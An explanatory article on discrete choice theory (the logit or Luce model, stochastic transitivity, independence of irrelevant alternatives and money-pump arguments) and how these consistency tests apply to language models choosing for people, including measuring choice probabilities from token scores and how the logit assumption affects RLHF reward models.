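# Testing whether language models choose consistently: choice probabilities, transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives

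## What a choice probability is, and what transitivity and independence require

Discrete choice analysis is a set of methods for studying how people pick one option from a limited set, such as whether to drive or take the bus to work, which job offer to accept, or which candidate to vote for. It grew out of experimental psychology in the 1920s, and economists adopted it from about 1960 to study occupations, housing, transport and shopping. People who face the same options do not always choose the same one, so the analyst describes a chooser by the probability of picking each option and infers from these probabilities what the chooser values.

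Researchers now apply these methods to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Much of this work focuses on two consistency requirements. Transitivity concerns whether choices between different pairs of options are consistent with each other. Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) concerns how adding or removing a third option affects the relative probabilities of choosing the other two.

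### Menus and choice probabilities

A menu is the set of options offered in one decision. A choice probability is the probability that a chooser picks a given option from a given menu, and the probabilities across a menu add up to one. *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection* (Alós-Ferrer and Mihm, 2024) formally defines a dataset as a collection of menus and the frequency with which the chooser picked each option from each menu. Four options can form eleven menus of two or more, and most experiments cover only some of the possible menus.

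With human subjects, the analyst cannot observe a choice probability directly, but can estimate it by repeating the decision and counting how often each option is chosen. The observed share approaches the probability as the number of repetitions grows (McFadden 1976, *Quantal Choice Analysis*). A probability of 0.7 for tea over coffee may mean that 70% of a population prefers tea, or that one person picks tea on 70% of occasions. *Moderate Utility*, by He and Natenzon, notes that econometricians usually mean the population, while psychologists and experimental economists usually mean the individual. The mathematics is the same for both, so one cannot tell from the numbers alone which interpretation is right.

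### Random utility and the logit model

In a random utility model, each option i has a total value U_i = V_i + e_i. V_i is the steady part, and e_i is a random term that stands for passing moods, errors of perception and anything else the analyst has not measured. The chooser takes the option with the highest total, so an option with a lower V can still be chosen if its random term is large enough.

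The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed this model in 1927 with normally distributed random terms, which leads to awkward integrals once a menu has more than two options. A different distribution gives a simple formula. If the random terms are independent of one another and follow what statisticians call the type I extreme value distribution, then, as Rodríguez, in *The Conditional Logit Model*, sets out, the probability of each option is proportional to the exponential of its value. This is the logit model:

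P(i) = exp(k V_i) / sum_j exp(k V_j)

The sum runs over every option on the menu. The number k is the scale, which sets how strongly a difference in value moves the choice. Take three options, A, B and C, with values 2, 1 and 0, and a scale of 1. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Other scales give other probabilities for the same values:

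| Scale k | A (value 2) | B (value 1) | C (value 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| 3 | 0.950 | 0.047 | 0.002 |

At a scale of zero the values make no difference. At a high scale the choice is nearly certain.

Analysts often work with log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of two options' probabilities. In the logit model, the log-odds of A against B are k(V_A − V_B), which is 1 in the example. They stay the same if we add the same amount to every value, or if we double the scale k and halve all the values. An analyst therefore can't tell from choices alone whether a chooser cares a great deal about a difference or responds very regularly to small differences, and has to fix either the scale or the units of value before estimating the other.

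The psychologist R. Duncan Luce had derived an equivalent formula in 1959 from a requirement on the probabilities themselves (the IIA condition below), without using random terms. The logit model is therefore also called the Luce model. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm point out that the same formula is known as the softmax function in neuroscience and cognitive psychology.

### Raw scores, token probabilities and temperature

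Softmax is also the last step in a language model. The model handles text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt, it computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities for the next token:

P(token i) = exp(s_i / T) / sum_j exp(s_j / T)

Here s_i is the raw score of token i, and T is the temperature, a setting that the user or developer can often change. (Engineers call the raw scores "logits", which is easily confused with the logit model.) Suppose only three tokens have scores high enough to matter, and their scores are 5, 4 and 3. At a temperature of 1 their probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, as in the example above, because only the differences between scores affect the probabilities. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 makes the probabilities more unequal, at 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, while raising it to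 2 makes them more equal, at 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the top-scoring token approaches 1. The scale k therefore plays the same role as 1/T.

A language model does not necessarily choose as the logit model predicts. A raw score reflects how likely a token is to come next, which may not match the value of the option that the token stands for. More importantly, the softmax formula applies to one prompt at a time. If a researcher adds a third option to the prompt, the model computes new scores for every token, including those for the original two options. *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data* (Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander, 2019) describes a "universal logit" model in which each option may have a different value on every menu. This model has the softmax form but can represent any pattern of choice. Softmax therefore guarantees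 neither transitivity nor IIA, and experiments are needed to find out whether a given language model satisfies them.

### Transitivity

Firm preferences are transitive if a chooser who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. If the chooser instead prefers C to A, the preferences form a cycle, and no ranking of the three options can describe them.

Choice probabilities need a version that allows for some variation. Suppose that a chooser picks A over B with probability 0.6 and B over C with probability 0.8. Weak stochastic transitivity requires only that A beat C at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires that A beat C at least as often as the larger of the two figures, so at least 0.8. He and Natenzon study an intermediate version, moderate transitivity, under which the probability must exceed the smaller figure, 0.6. (It may equal the smaller figure only if all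 three probabilities are the same.)

The logit model satisfies strong transitivity and also requires log-odds to add, which means that the odds multiply. If the probability of choosing A over B is 0.6 and that of choosing B over C is 0.8, the odds are 1.5 and 4. The odds of choosing A over C must then be 6, a probability of 0.857. A measured value of 0.82 would satisfy strong transitivity but count against the logit model, given enough data to rule out chance.

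People regularly break the strong version, often because some pairs are harder to compare than others. The statistician L. J. Savage imagined a child who cannot decide between a bicycle and a pony, but who would immediately choose the same bicycle with a bell over the one without. Strong transitivity would then require the child to choose the bicycle with the bell over the pony every time, even though a bell would not settle that choice. Tversky and Russo found the same pattern in 1969 when they asked prison inmates in Michigan to pick the larger of two rectangles. As He and Natenzon report the figures, two rectangles of equal area but different shape split the choices evenly. A slightly larger third rectangle won 85% of the time against the one it resembled, but only 67% against the one with the different shape. Strong transitivity requires the second figure to be at least 85% too. The inmates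 found the second comparison harder, but their view of size was consistent.

The weak version, by contrast, permits too much. A chooser could pick A over B 95% of the time, B over C 95% of the time, and A over C only 51% of the time, and still pass. Yet no mixture of consistent rankings could produce those numbers. Any single ranking makes at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A" true, so across any mixture of rankings their probabilities can add up to at most 2. Here they add up to 0.95 + 0.95 + 0.49, or 2.39. This limit is a simple case of a general condition that McFadden gives for deciding whether choice probabilities could have come from a random utility model.

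A population of perfectly consistent people can also fail the weak version. If a third of them rank the options A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then two thirds choose A over B, two thirds B over C, and two thirds C over A. The group's choices form a cycle although no member's do. A single chooser who shifted among these three rankings from one occasion to the next could produce the same figures. A failure of weak transitivity therefore rules out one stable ranking with symmetrical noise, but it does not show that the chooser held a cyclical preference at any one moment.

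### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

IIA requires the ratio of any two options' choice probabilities to be the same on every menu that contains both. In the three-option example with a scale of 1, A is 2.72 times as likely to be chosen as B. Removing C raises the probabilities of A and B to 0.731 and 0.269, and the ratio is still 2.72. C's share is divided between A and B in proportion to their earlier probabilities.

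That the logit model implies this takes one line:

P(i) / P(j) = exp(k V_i) / exp(k V_j) = exp(k(V_i − V_j))

The other options enter the formula only through the sum in the denominator, which cancels in the ratio. Seshadri and colleagues note that the logit model is also the only random utility model that satisfies IIA, so testing IIA is a way of testing the logit model. A direct test compares the ratio of two options' choice probabilities on two menus that contain them both, such as a menu of A, B and C and a menu of A, B and D. Data from pairs alone do not allow this comparison, because any two options appear together on at most one menu.

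Economists accept an assumption as strong as IIA because it saves a lot of work. If people choose from three options with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, IIA gives every pairwise probability without further data, so the first option must be chosen over either of the others eight times out of nine. In McFadden's *Modeling the Choice of Residential Location*, IIA allows an analyst to estimate what households value using only a sample of the available dwellings, without listing every dwelling in the city. But where IIA is false, predictions about new menus can be badly wrong.

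In 1960, a year after Luce's work appeared, the economist Gérard Debreu raised the main objection to the model, which is that it gives too much probability to options that are near copies of each other. In the usual illustration, commuters value a car and a red bus equally, so each has a probability of 1/2. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its colour. Three options of equal value have equal exponentials, so the logit model gives each a probability of 1/3, as Bierlaire shows in *Nested logit models*. This implies that a third of the drivers would switch to the bus because of the new colour. Anyone would expect drivers to keep driving and bus passengers to divide between the two colours, giving probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The ratio of car to red bus would then change from 1:1 to 2:1, which violates IIA.

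The same mistake arises when an option is removed. In Rodríguez's example, half of the travellers take a train and a quarter take each of two buses, one red and one blue. If the blue bus is withdrawn, its passengers would presumably take the red bus, so the train and the red bus would each carry half of the travellers. The logit model instead predicts twice as many people on the train as on the bus.

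The model goes wrong because it assumes that the random terms are independent. Anything that makes a commuter favour the red bus on a given morning, such as a dislike of parking, makes them favour the blue bus just as much. McFadden uses a version of the bicycle and pony example, with two bicycles that differ only in colour, to show that any model based solely on the average value of each option makes the same mistake, whatever function it uses. To avoid it, a model needs some information about which options resemble each other, and economists have since built several models that include it.

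### Other conditions with the same name

None of the commuters in the bus example behaves irrationally. Half of them like driving best, the other half like the bus best and do not care about its colour, and all of them get what they want. This is easy to miss because economists also use the name IIA for a rule of rational choice, under which the best option on a menu must remain the best after other options are removed. (The rule is also called Sen's condition alpha or Chernoff's condition.) An online statistics guide, *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*, illustrates the rule with a story in which the comedian Groucho Marx orders steak when the specials are steak, fish and chicken, then changes his order to chicken when the waiter tells him there is no fish.

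Groucho breaks the rational-choice rule. The commuters obey it but break the constant-ratio condition. A chooser can also satisfy the constant-ratio condition and break the rational-choice rule. Someone who follows the logit model exactly satisfies the condition but draws new random terms for each choice, so they may order steak one evening and chicken the next, when the fish has run out.

John Nash used a similar condition, which involves no probabilities, in the theory of bargaining. The theory covers which agreement two parties should reach, given all the possible agreements and what each party gets if the talks fail. Nash required the solution to stay the same when other possible agreements are removed, provided that the outcome of failed talks doesn't change. This is the rational-choice rule applied to a pair of bargainers, and *Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives and Revealed Group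 Preferences* (Peters and Wakker, 1991) connects it to the idea that a group's agreements reveal a preference.

Kenneth Arrow's condition, from the theory of voting, is less closely related. Arrow studied procedures that combine many people's rankings into one ranking for society. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem*, the condition requires society's comparison of any two options to depend only on how individuals rank those two. If some voters change their minds about C, and nobody changes their mind about A and B, society's ordering of A and B must stay the same. The menu stays fixed and only the voters' opinions change. Arrow added to the confusion by illustrating the condition with an election in which a candidate dies, which changes the menu but not the voters' opinions.

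### Two uses of "conditional"

The word "conditional" is similarly confusing. Daniel McFadden introduced the conditional logit model in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*, a 1972 working paper published in 1974. The model uses the logit formula and calculates each option's value from that option's characteristics, such as price and travel time, with the same set of weights for every option. In the usual multinomial logit model, the analyst instead explains choices by the chooser's characteristics, such as income, and estimates separate weights for each option. Rodríguez distinguishes the two names this way, but many authors use them interchangeably.

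A conditional choice probability, by contrast, is the probability that a decision maker takes a given action in a given state. The term comes from the study of repeated decisions, where each action affects later options and rewards. *Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models* (Hotz and Miller, 1993) illustrates it with a couple who decide in each period whether to be sterilised, which they cannot reverse. In the simplest version, the state is the number of years since the couple married and the number of children they have. One conditional choice probability, for example, is the probability that a couple with two children after six years of marriage chooses sterilisation now. An analyst can estimate it from the share of couples in that state who do so. Hotz and Miller used such probabilities to estimate people's preferences without solving the whole decision problem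 again for every guess at those preferences.

A conditional choice probability can follow the logit formula, as it does in the sterilisation example. The value of an action then includes both the immediate benefits and the future benefits the couple expects from it. Older papers may use the term differently. In his work on residential location, McFadden uses "conditional choice probability" for the probability that a household chooses a particular dwelling given that it has already chosen a community. The condition there is another part of the same choice, not the state the household is in.

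## Why inconsistent choices matter when a model decides for someone

Language models now negotiate for people, advise households on saving and summarise the information that lenders use. In each case the model acts for someone else, whom economists call the principal. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that a principal can't say in advance what they want in every decision that might come up, so the model's own tendencies determine the remaining choices. The right choice between higher return and lower risk depends only on what the principal values. Someone who doesn't know those values can still check whether the model's choices are consistent with one another, for example by testing for transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives.

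### The money pump

The best-known argument for transitivity is that a chooser with cyclical preferences can lose money without limit. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) opens with an example about a professor and a dean in 1955. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, contract B an associate professorship at $5,500, and contract C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The professor prefers A to B and B to C, because in each case the more prestigious job pays only slightly less. But the professor also prefers C to A, because C pays $1,000 more.

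The professor starts with contract A and pays the dean $20 to swap it for C. The professor then pays another $20 to swap C for B, and a third $20 to swap B for A. The professor now has the original contract and $60 less, and the dean can offer the same swaps again. If a language model chose this way on someone's behalf, a trader could take that person's money by the same steps.

The argument assumes that the chooser will pay something for each swap. *Intransitive Preferences You Can’t Pump*, a forum post, objects that a preference might be too weak to justify even the smallest payment anyone can arrange. Gustafsson assumes that anyone who strictly prefers one thing to another does so by some margin, and would therefore pay at least a small amount to get it.

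### Noisy choosers lose fees too

A chooser can also lose money this way without having cyclical preferences. Suppose a chooser values A at $2, B at $1 and C at nothing, and follows the logit model with a scale of 1 per dollar. The chooser's choices satisfy even strong stochastic transitivity. A trader offers the same swaps in the same order, charges $1 for each, and repeats each offer until the chooser accepts it.

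Moving from C to B gains $1 and costs a $1 fee, so the chooser accepts half the time, and the same is true of moving from B to A. Moving from A to C loses $2 and costs another $1 fee, so the probability of accepting is 1/(1 + e^3), or 0.047. The three swaps take 2, 2 and 21 offers on average, so after about 25 offers the chooser is back at A and has paid $3. A chooser with cyclical preferences who was willing to pay the fee would have lost $3 in three offers.

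With a scale of 3, the full circle would take about 8,100 offers. If the three options were worth the same and the scale were 1, the chooser would accept each offer with probability 0.27 and lose about $27 per hundred offers. The loss therefore depends on how noisy the choices are and how close the options are in value, and a loss alone does not show that the chooser's preferences are intransitive.

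A tester can separate the two explanations by running the circle of trades in reverse. A consistent cyclical chooser holding A refuses to pay for B, so the trader earns nothing. The noisy chooser in the example completes the reverse circle in about 18 offers, fewer than it needed in the original direction.

Whether inconsistent choices do harm depends on why they vary. If a person's tastes change from day to day and they pay a fee to swap one option for another, each swap may have been worth its fee at the time. When a language model's choices vary because it samples tokens at random, the person it decides for gets nothing for the fees.

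Purchase records raise a similar problem. Suppose a shopper buys 3 kg of coffee at $2 a kilo in a month when their income is high, and 1 kg at $1 a kilo in a month when it is low. The shopper spends $7 in total but could have bought the same 4 kg for $5 by swapping the two quantities. Economists count this as a money pump, but a change in income can explain it even if the shopper's tastes stay the same. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024) explains that purchase data contain no money pump if and only if they fit a model in which the shopper subtracts the price from the value of the goods and every dollar counts the same. Fitting this model is a stronger requirement than transitivity.

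### Looking ahead

Philosophers have long replied that a chooser who foresees the whole scheme can stop it. The professor can work backwards from the last offer. If they held B, they would pay to return to A, so accepting B would leave them with A and $60 poorer. They would therefore refuse B and keep C. So the professor makes only the first swap, paying $20 for C, which they prefer to A.

Wlodek Rabinowicz answered this reply in *Money Pump with Foresight*, which describes a trader who persists after a refusal. With the right sequence of repeated offers, even a chooser who reasons backwards ends up paying. Two decades later, in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz criticized that answer for assuming that the chooser would go on choosing rationally, and expect to do so, even after an irrational choice.

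*Money-Pump Arguments* avoids this assumption with what it calls the Upfront Money Pump. In terms of the professor's contracts, the dean makes up to three offers, and accepting any of them ends the meeting:

1. The professor pays $20 and keeps A.
2. The professor swaps A for B.
3. The professor swaps A for C.

If the talks reached the last offer, the professor would take C. Refusing B would therefore leave them with C, and they prefer B, so they would accept it. Refusing to pay the $20 would then leave them with B, and they prefer A even at a cost of $20. So the professor pays at once for A, which they could have kept by refusing all three offers. Each choice this reasoning recommends would end the meeting, so the professor never has to predict what they would do after a mistake. A longer series of offers can raise the bill above $1 million.

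A chooser might avoid the losses by planning to refuse every offer and keeping to the plan. Gustafsson replies that keeping to the plan means taking A at the last offer, when the professor prefers C. If the professor changes their preferences to keep to the plan, they concede that the original preferences were at fault. This reply concerns what is rational for the chooser, but a principal who only wants to limit losses could forbid an AI agent to pay for anything it already holds.

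The philosophical argument also does not depend on how likely anyone is to meet such a trader. Gustafsson holds that whether preferences are rational should not depend on luck, so a possible loss is enough to show that they are irrational. A principal does care about likelihood, and cycles can do damage in more ordinary settings where no one charges a fee. Suppose an agent compares three suppliers two at a time and keeps the winner. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, then starting with A against B leads to C, starting with B against C leads to A, and starting with A against C leads to B. Whoever sets the order therefore decides which supplier wins.

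### Steering and forecasting

IIA concerns another way to influence the result, by changing which options are offered. Suppose a booking agent chooses each of two hotels half the time, and the website earns more from one of them. The website adds a room at that hotel that is worse and more expensive than the original. If the original room's share then rises to 60%, the website gets 100 more bookings per thousand at the more profitable hotel without offering anyone a better deal.

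Buchanan and Foster found an effect that could allow this kind of steering. They asked language models to choose between assets described by expected return and risk. Adding a third asset that was strictly dominated could change how strongly a model favoured one of the original two. The ranking of the assets stayed fairly stable, so the change affected choices only when the model was close to indifferent. This is because an increase of 0.5 in log-odds raises a probability of 50% to 62%, but raises 95% only to 97%.

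A chooser who satisfies IIA can still fall for some tricks of this kind. A logit chooser with a scale of 1 who values A one unit above B chooses A 73% of the time. If the seller of B lists it under ten different names, the chooser is still 2.72 times as likely to choose A as any one listing of B, as IIA requires, but now chooses A only 21% of the time. A chooser who recognised that the ten listings were the same product could keep choosing A 73% of the time, but that would violate IIA.

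If an agent's choices satisfy IIA, its principal can also predict how it will choose from menus that were never tested. Ten options can form 1,013 menus of two or more, and nobody can test more than a few of them before deploying an agent. Under IIA, nine pairwise probabilities that link all ten options are enough to predict the rest, while without IIA even all 45 pairs may not be enough.

In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) prove that infinitely many versions of a random utility model fit any given set of pairwise choice probabilities if the model's random terms are normally distributed and may be correlated. Correlation here means that whoever likes one option unusually well may also like another. If all the options have the same average value, every pair splits evenly whatever the correlations are, but the split on a menu of three could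 be a third each, or close to a half, a quarter and a quarter. Choices from menus of three are enough to tell the versions apart.

### When the menu should change the choice

The bus example shows that a sensible chooser can violate IIA when some options are near copies. This can also happen when the menu gives information about the options on it. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa gave the classic example in 1957. A diner in an unfamiliar restaurant can have salmon or steak, and orders the salmon because he doubts that the kitchen can cook a good steak. The waiter then returns and says the restaurant also serves snails and frogs' legs. The diner detests both, but he takes them as a sign of a good kitchen and changes his order to steak.

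Amartya Sen discussed similar cases in the 1990s under the name "menu dependence". Someone may accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea but go home if offered a choice of tea or cocaine, because the offer of cocaine reveals something about the host. A polite guest leaves the last apple in the bowl but would take one if there were two, because the menu changes what taking an apple means. The diner and both of Sen's guests, unlike the commuters, violate the rational-choice rule as well as the constant-ratio condition.

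Such choices can be consistent if the options are described more fully. Steak from a good kitchen and steak from a doubtful one are different meals, so the diner has not changed his mind about either. A fuller description can also remove an apparent cycle. *Money-Pump Arguments* gives the example of someone who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and visiting Rome to mountaineering, but would choose mountaineering over staying at home because refusing the mountain would be cowardly. If "staying at home" and "staying at home out of cowardice" are treated as separate outcomes, the preferences need not form a cycle.

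Taken too far, this would excuse any inconsistency, since any two choices differ in some detail. Gustafsson therefore counts two outcomes as different only if it is rational to care about the difference. It is rational to care about cowardice, but not about the mere fact that a mountain trip was on the menu. For an AI agent, the relevant differences are the ones its principal cares about. Whoever writes the menu may also know how the agent will read it and take advantage of that. For example, a restaurant with a poor kitchen could list frogs' legs that it never intends to cook.

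### IIA in the training of language models

Developers also build IIA into the training of language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people pick the better of two answers to the same prompt. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which scores each answer, and then adjust the language model to produce answers that score highly. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, the usual method assumes a logit model with two options, called the Bradley-Terry model, in which the scores take the place of the values.

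*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, December 2023) shows what can go wrong if people choose from menus of more than two answers and the developer still assumes a logit form. Suppose 60% of people like one kind of answer, 40% like another, and nobody cares which answer of their favourite kind they get. On a menu with two answers of the popular kind and one of the other, the choice probabilities are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. A logit model can match these figures only by scoring the less popular kind higher, by ln(4/3), or 0.29. Trained on pairs with one answer of each kind, the same model would score the popular kind higher by ln(3/2), or 0.41.

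In a simulation with the same 60:40 split, the answers on the menus came from a language model that produced the popular kind 80% of the time. Training on people's choices from pairs led to a model that gave the popular kind, but training on choices from longer menus led to one that almost always gave the other kind. The reversal happens when, on menus that contain both kinds, the popular kind makes up a larger share of the answers than of people's choices. For menus of four in this simulation, those shares work out at 66% and 60%. Starting with a model that already gave mostly popular answers therefore made the outcome worse.

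Xu and colleagues also tested the effect on real text, using the question of whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 gave short answers and GPT-4 gave fuller ones. GPT-4 also stood in for human judges, with instructions to look for a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70% of the time. A reward model trained on 800 pairs picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test cases. Another, trained on 800 menus that each had one short answer and three fuller ones, did worse than guessing and tended to score the short answers higher. The judges still chose a fuller answer about 70% of the time, but the three fuller answers split that share, so each was chosen about 23% of the time, compared with 30% for the short one.

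Xu and colleagues suggest that turning each choice from a long menu into several pairwise choices might help, though they warn that this could have its own flaws. The obvious method is to count the chosen answer as beating each of the other three. This fails in the Oppenheimer example because, in every hundred menus, the short answers would win 90 comparisons against fuller ones and lose 70.

This evidence comes from one prompt, simulated judges and old models. Xu and colleagues say the flaw is not pronounced in the standard method, which uses pairs of answers, but they found that some other training methods fail even with pairs. One of them, inclusive learning, is meant to produce each kind of answer in proportion to its popularity. If there are 10 ways to word the answer that 60% of people prefer and 100 ways to word the other, the trained model gives the popular answer only 13% of the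 time. Long answers can usually be worded in more ways than short ones, so such methods would tend to favour long answers.

Later work found that the standard method also has problems when the people making the comparisons disagree. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang explain in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) that the reward model then ranks answers by their average win rate against all the others in the data. This resembles the Borda count, a voting rule that gives candidates points for each rival they beat on each ballot. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers B, R, G and 40% rank them R, G, B. With only B and R available, B comes first because it wins 60% of the time. Adding G, which everyone ranks below R, puts R first, because R then wins 70% of its comparisons on average and B wins 60%. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reports a reversal of this kind in a simulation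 of the full training process. The trained model gave nearly all its probability to B when there were two options, and to R when there were three.

Near copies can have the same effect. Procaccia and colleagues trained reward models on descriptions of Paris, using a language model to simulate judges who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Descriptions that focused on romance scored highest at first, but descriptions that focused on art scored highest after the researchers added near copies of some answers. Giving less weight to answers that closely resemble others kept the scores roughly stable. The researchers chose this example to show the problem and don't claim to know how common near copies are in real training data.

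*Jackpot!* proposes another remedy, a voting rule called maximal lotteries. It chooses the answer that a majority prefers to each of the others, if there is one, and otherwise picks at random with suitable probabilities. In the simulation, it chose B whether or not G was present. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) offers several training objectives that correspond to different voting rules, so developers can choose one deliberately. The logit assumption remains common, however, and *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, from June 2026, describes it as typical of RLHF.

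### Which violations harm a principal

When a model's choice changes because the options changed, a useful test is whether the person it is choosing for would want that change if they knew how the options differed. That person would want the model to treat ten listings of one product as one product, and to avoid a seller whose other offers suggest fraud. Both responses can violate independence of irrelevant alternatives, and a model that always satisfied it would serve the person worse.

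Nobody would want a choice between two assets to depend on a third that is worse than one of them and reveals nothing about either. The harm may be small when the two assets are almost equally good for the person the model acts for. But a model can be nearly indifferent between two options when the choice matters a great deal to that person, and whoever writes the menu could then do serious harm with a small change to it. The same model may also act for many people, so a seller who finds a menu that changes its choice for one person can use that menu on the rest.

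Cycles are harder to defend when the agent has the same information about each option throughout, because the result then depends on the order in which it compares them. Random variation can do as much harm as a cycle if someone can easily repeat an offer, but it is easier to reduce, for instance by lowering the temperature. Letting a model reason before it answers may also help. In *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026), models that reasoned first satisfied a set of rationality conditions, including transitivity, more often than models that did not.

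## Getting choice probabilities out of a language model

Researchers can only estimate a person's choice probabilities from repeated choices, but they can sometimes read a language model's directly. They write the menu into a prompt, restrict the answer to one token, and either read the model's raw scores for the possible answers or ask the same question many times and count the answers.

### Writing the menu

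Buchanan and Foster used this procedure to study investment choices. They asked the model to choose between two portfolios, A and B, given the expected return and standard deviation of each (a measure of how far returns spread around their average). One portfolio might have an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and the other 12% and 20%. They told the model to answer only A or B and ended the prompt with "I choose Option", so the natural next token is one of the two letters.

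A single letter can correspond to several tokens. The vocabulary of Llama 3.1, a model from Meta, has seven tokens that spell A, because versions that differ in case or in having a leading space are separate tokens. The researcher has to add up the probabilities of all seven.

Some probability also falls on tokens that are not on the menu, such as an asterisk that begins bold text. This share was tiny for most of the models Buchanan and Foster tested, but about a quarter for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. Researchers usually correct for this by dividing each label's probability by the total for all the labels, which leaves their log-odds unchanged. This assumes that answers beginning with other tokens would have split between the options in the same proportions. Suppose A has a probability of 0.45, B has 0.30, and 0.25 falls elsewhere. Dividing by 0.75 gives A 0.60, but if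 the model had eventually named an option every time, A's true share could be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.70.

Refusals are harder to handle, because a model may decline to choose for reasons that depend on the options. It may also say that it is picking at random, which Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, report is common in difficult ethical cases. They allow for this with an extra term. With probability a the model tosses a fair coin, and otherwise it follows the logit model:

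P(A over B) = a/2 + (1 − a) × (logit probability of A over B)

If a is 0.2, the language model chooses even a far better option at most 90% of the time. An analyst who left out the extra term would mistake this limit for a weaker preference.

### Reading scores or sampling answers

Open-weight models are those whose developers publish the parameters. Anyone with suitable hardware can run one once on a prompt and record the raw score of every token. Closed models run on the developer's computers, and developers differ in whether they provide token probabilities. Buchanan and Foster obtained them from Google but report that Anthropic and OpenAI do not provide them. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, did obtain them from OpenAI's GPT-5.2, though only for the five most likely tokens. Those were enough because the two labels held 99.99% of the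 probability on average. Their study had to leave out Anthropic's Claude.

If a service doesn't return probabilities, researchers can estimate them by sending the same prompt repeatedly and counting the answers. Buchanan and Foster sent each menu 20 to 50 times, depending on the test. To make the answers follow the model's own probabilities, they kept the temperature at 1 and switched off top-p sampling, a common setting that discards unlikely tokens. If A has a probability of 0.93 and B has 0.07, a top-p setting of 0.9 removes B, so the model appears certain to choose A.

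A temperature of zero has a similar effect. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used that setting and presented each choice ten times with the options in each order. Because the setting removes the randomness of sampling, repeating a prompt mostly returns the same answer, so the repetitions provide little information about how strongly the model favours it.

Counts give only an estimate. If n independent answers choose A with probability pA and B with probability pB, the standard error of the log-odds is approximately

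sqrt(1/(n pA) + 1/(n pB))

With 100 answers and even odds, this is sqrt(0.02 + 0.02), or 0.2. The rarer option dominates the error, so lopsided choices need many more answers for the same precision:

| Answers | Standard error at 50:50 | Standard error at 95:5 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.45 | 1.03 |
| 50 | 0.28 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| 400 | 0.10 | 0.23 |

A test of IIA compares estimates from two menus, so the errors in both add to the uncertainty. When the odds are near even, about 130 answers per menu are needed for a shift of 0.5 in the log-odds to equal two standard errors. If every answer is A, the estimated log-odds are infinite, and the data give only a lower limit. For example, choosing A in 20 out of 20 answers is still compatible with a probability of about 14% for B.

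Reading probabilities directly avoids this sampling error, but a hosted service may not return the same probabilities twice. In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) studied Jev, a commercial service that returns a probability for each option in a list. In one experiment, sending the same request three times gave differing results for 39.5% of the questions. They therefore ran every menu at least twice and subtracted the variation between identical requests from the variation between menus.

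### Why one-token choice is a logit model

Buchanan and Foster prove that sampling one token is equivalent to choosing by a logit model, with the tokens' raw scores in place of the values. Suppose each token i has a total of s_i + T e_i, where s_i is its raw score, T is the temperature, and the e_i are independent random terms that follow the type I extreme value distribution. The probability that a token has the highest total is then exactly the probability that softmax gives it.

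The proof starts from the condition for token i to win. Every other token j must satisfy

e_j < e_i + (s_i − s_j)/T

Under this distribution, a random term falls below x with probability exp(−exp(−x)). Hold e_i fixed and write t for exp(−e_i). Token j then loses to token i with probability exp(−t exp((s_j − s_i)/T)). The random terms are independent, so the probability that all the other tokens lose is the product of these expressions, and multiplying exponentials adds their exponents. Finally, average over the possible values of e_i. The density of t is exp(−t), which adds the one term missing from the sum, the term for i itself. What remains is

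P(i) = integral from 0 to infinity of exp(−K t) dt = 1/K, where K = sum_j exp((s_j − s_i)/T)

and 1/K is the softmax formula.

Open-weight models appeal to economists because an analyst can read the raw scores directly, without inferring them from choices or assuming a distribution for the random terms.

The result is only limited evidence about preferences, because any set of positive probabilities on a single menu has this form. If a chooser picks three options with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, for whatever reason, scores equal to the logarithms of those numbers reproduce them exactly at a temperature of 1. A perfect fit on one menu is therefore no evidence that the chooser follows a logit model across menus.

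The scores also change from one menu to the next. Suppose a model scores A one unit above B in one prompt, B one unit above C in a second, and C one unit above A in a third. The softmax formula gives the winner of each choice a probability of 0.73, and the three choices form a cycle. IIA can fail for the same reason. Rajput and colleagues read the probabilities of option names from a small open-weight model, Qwen3.5-4B-Base, and found that adding one option typically moved the log-odds between two others by about 1. A shift of that size turns an even choice into one of 73% to 27%.

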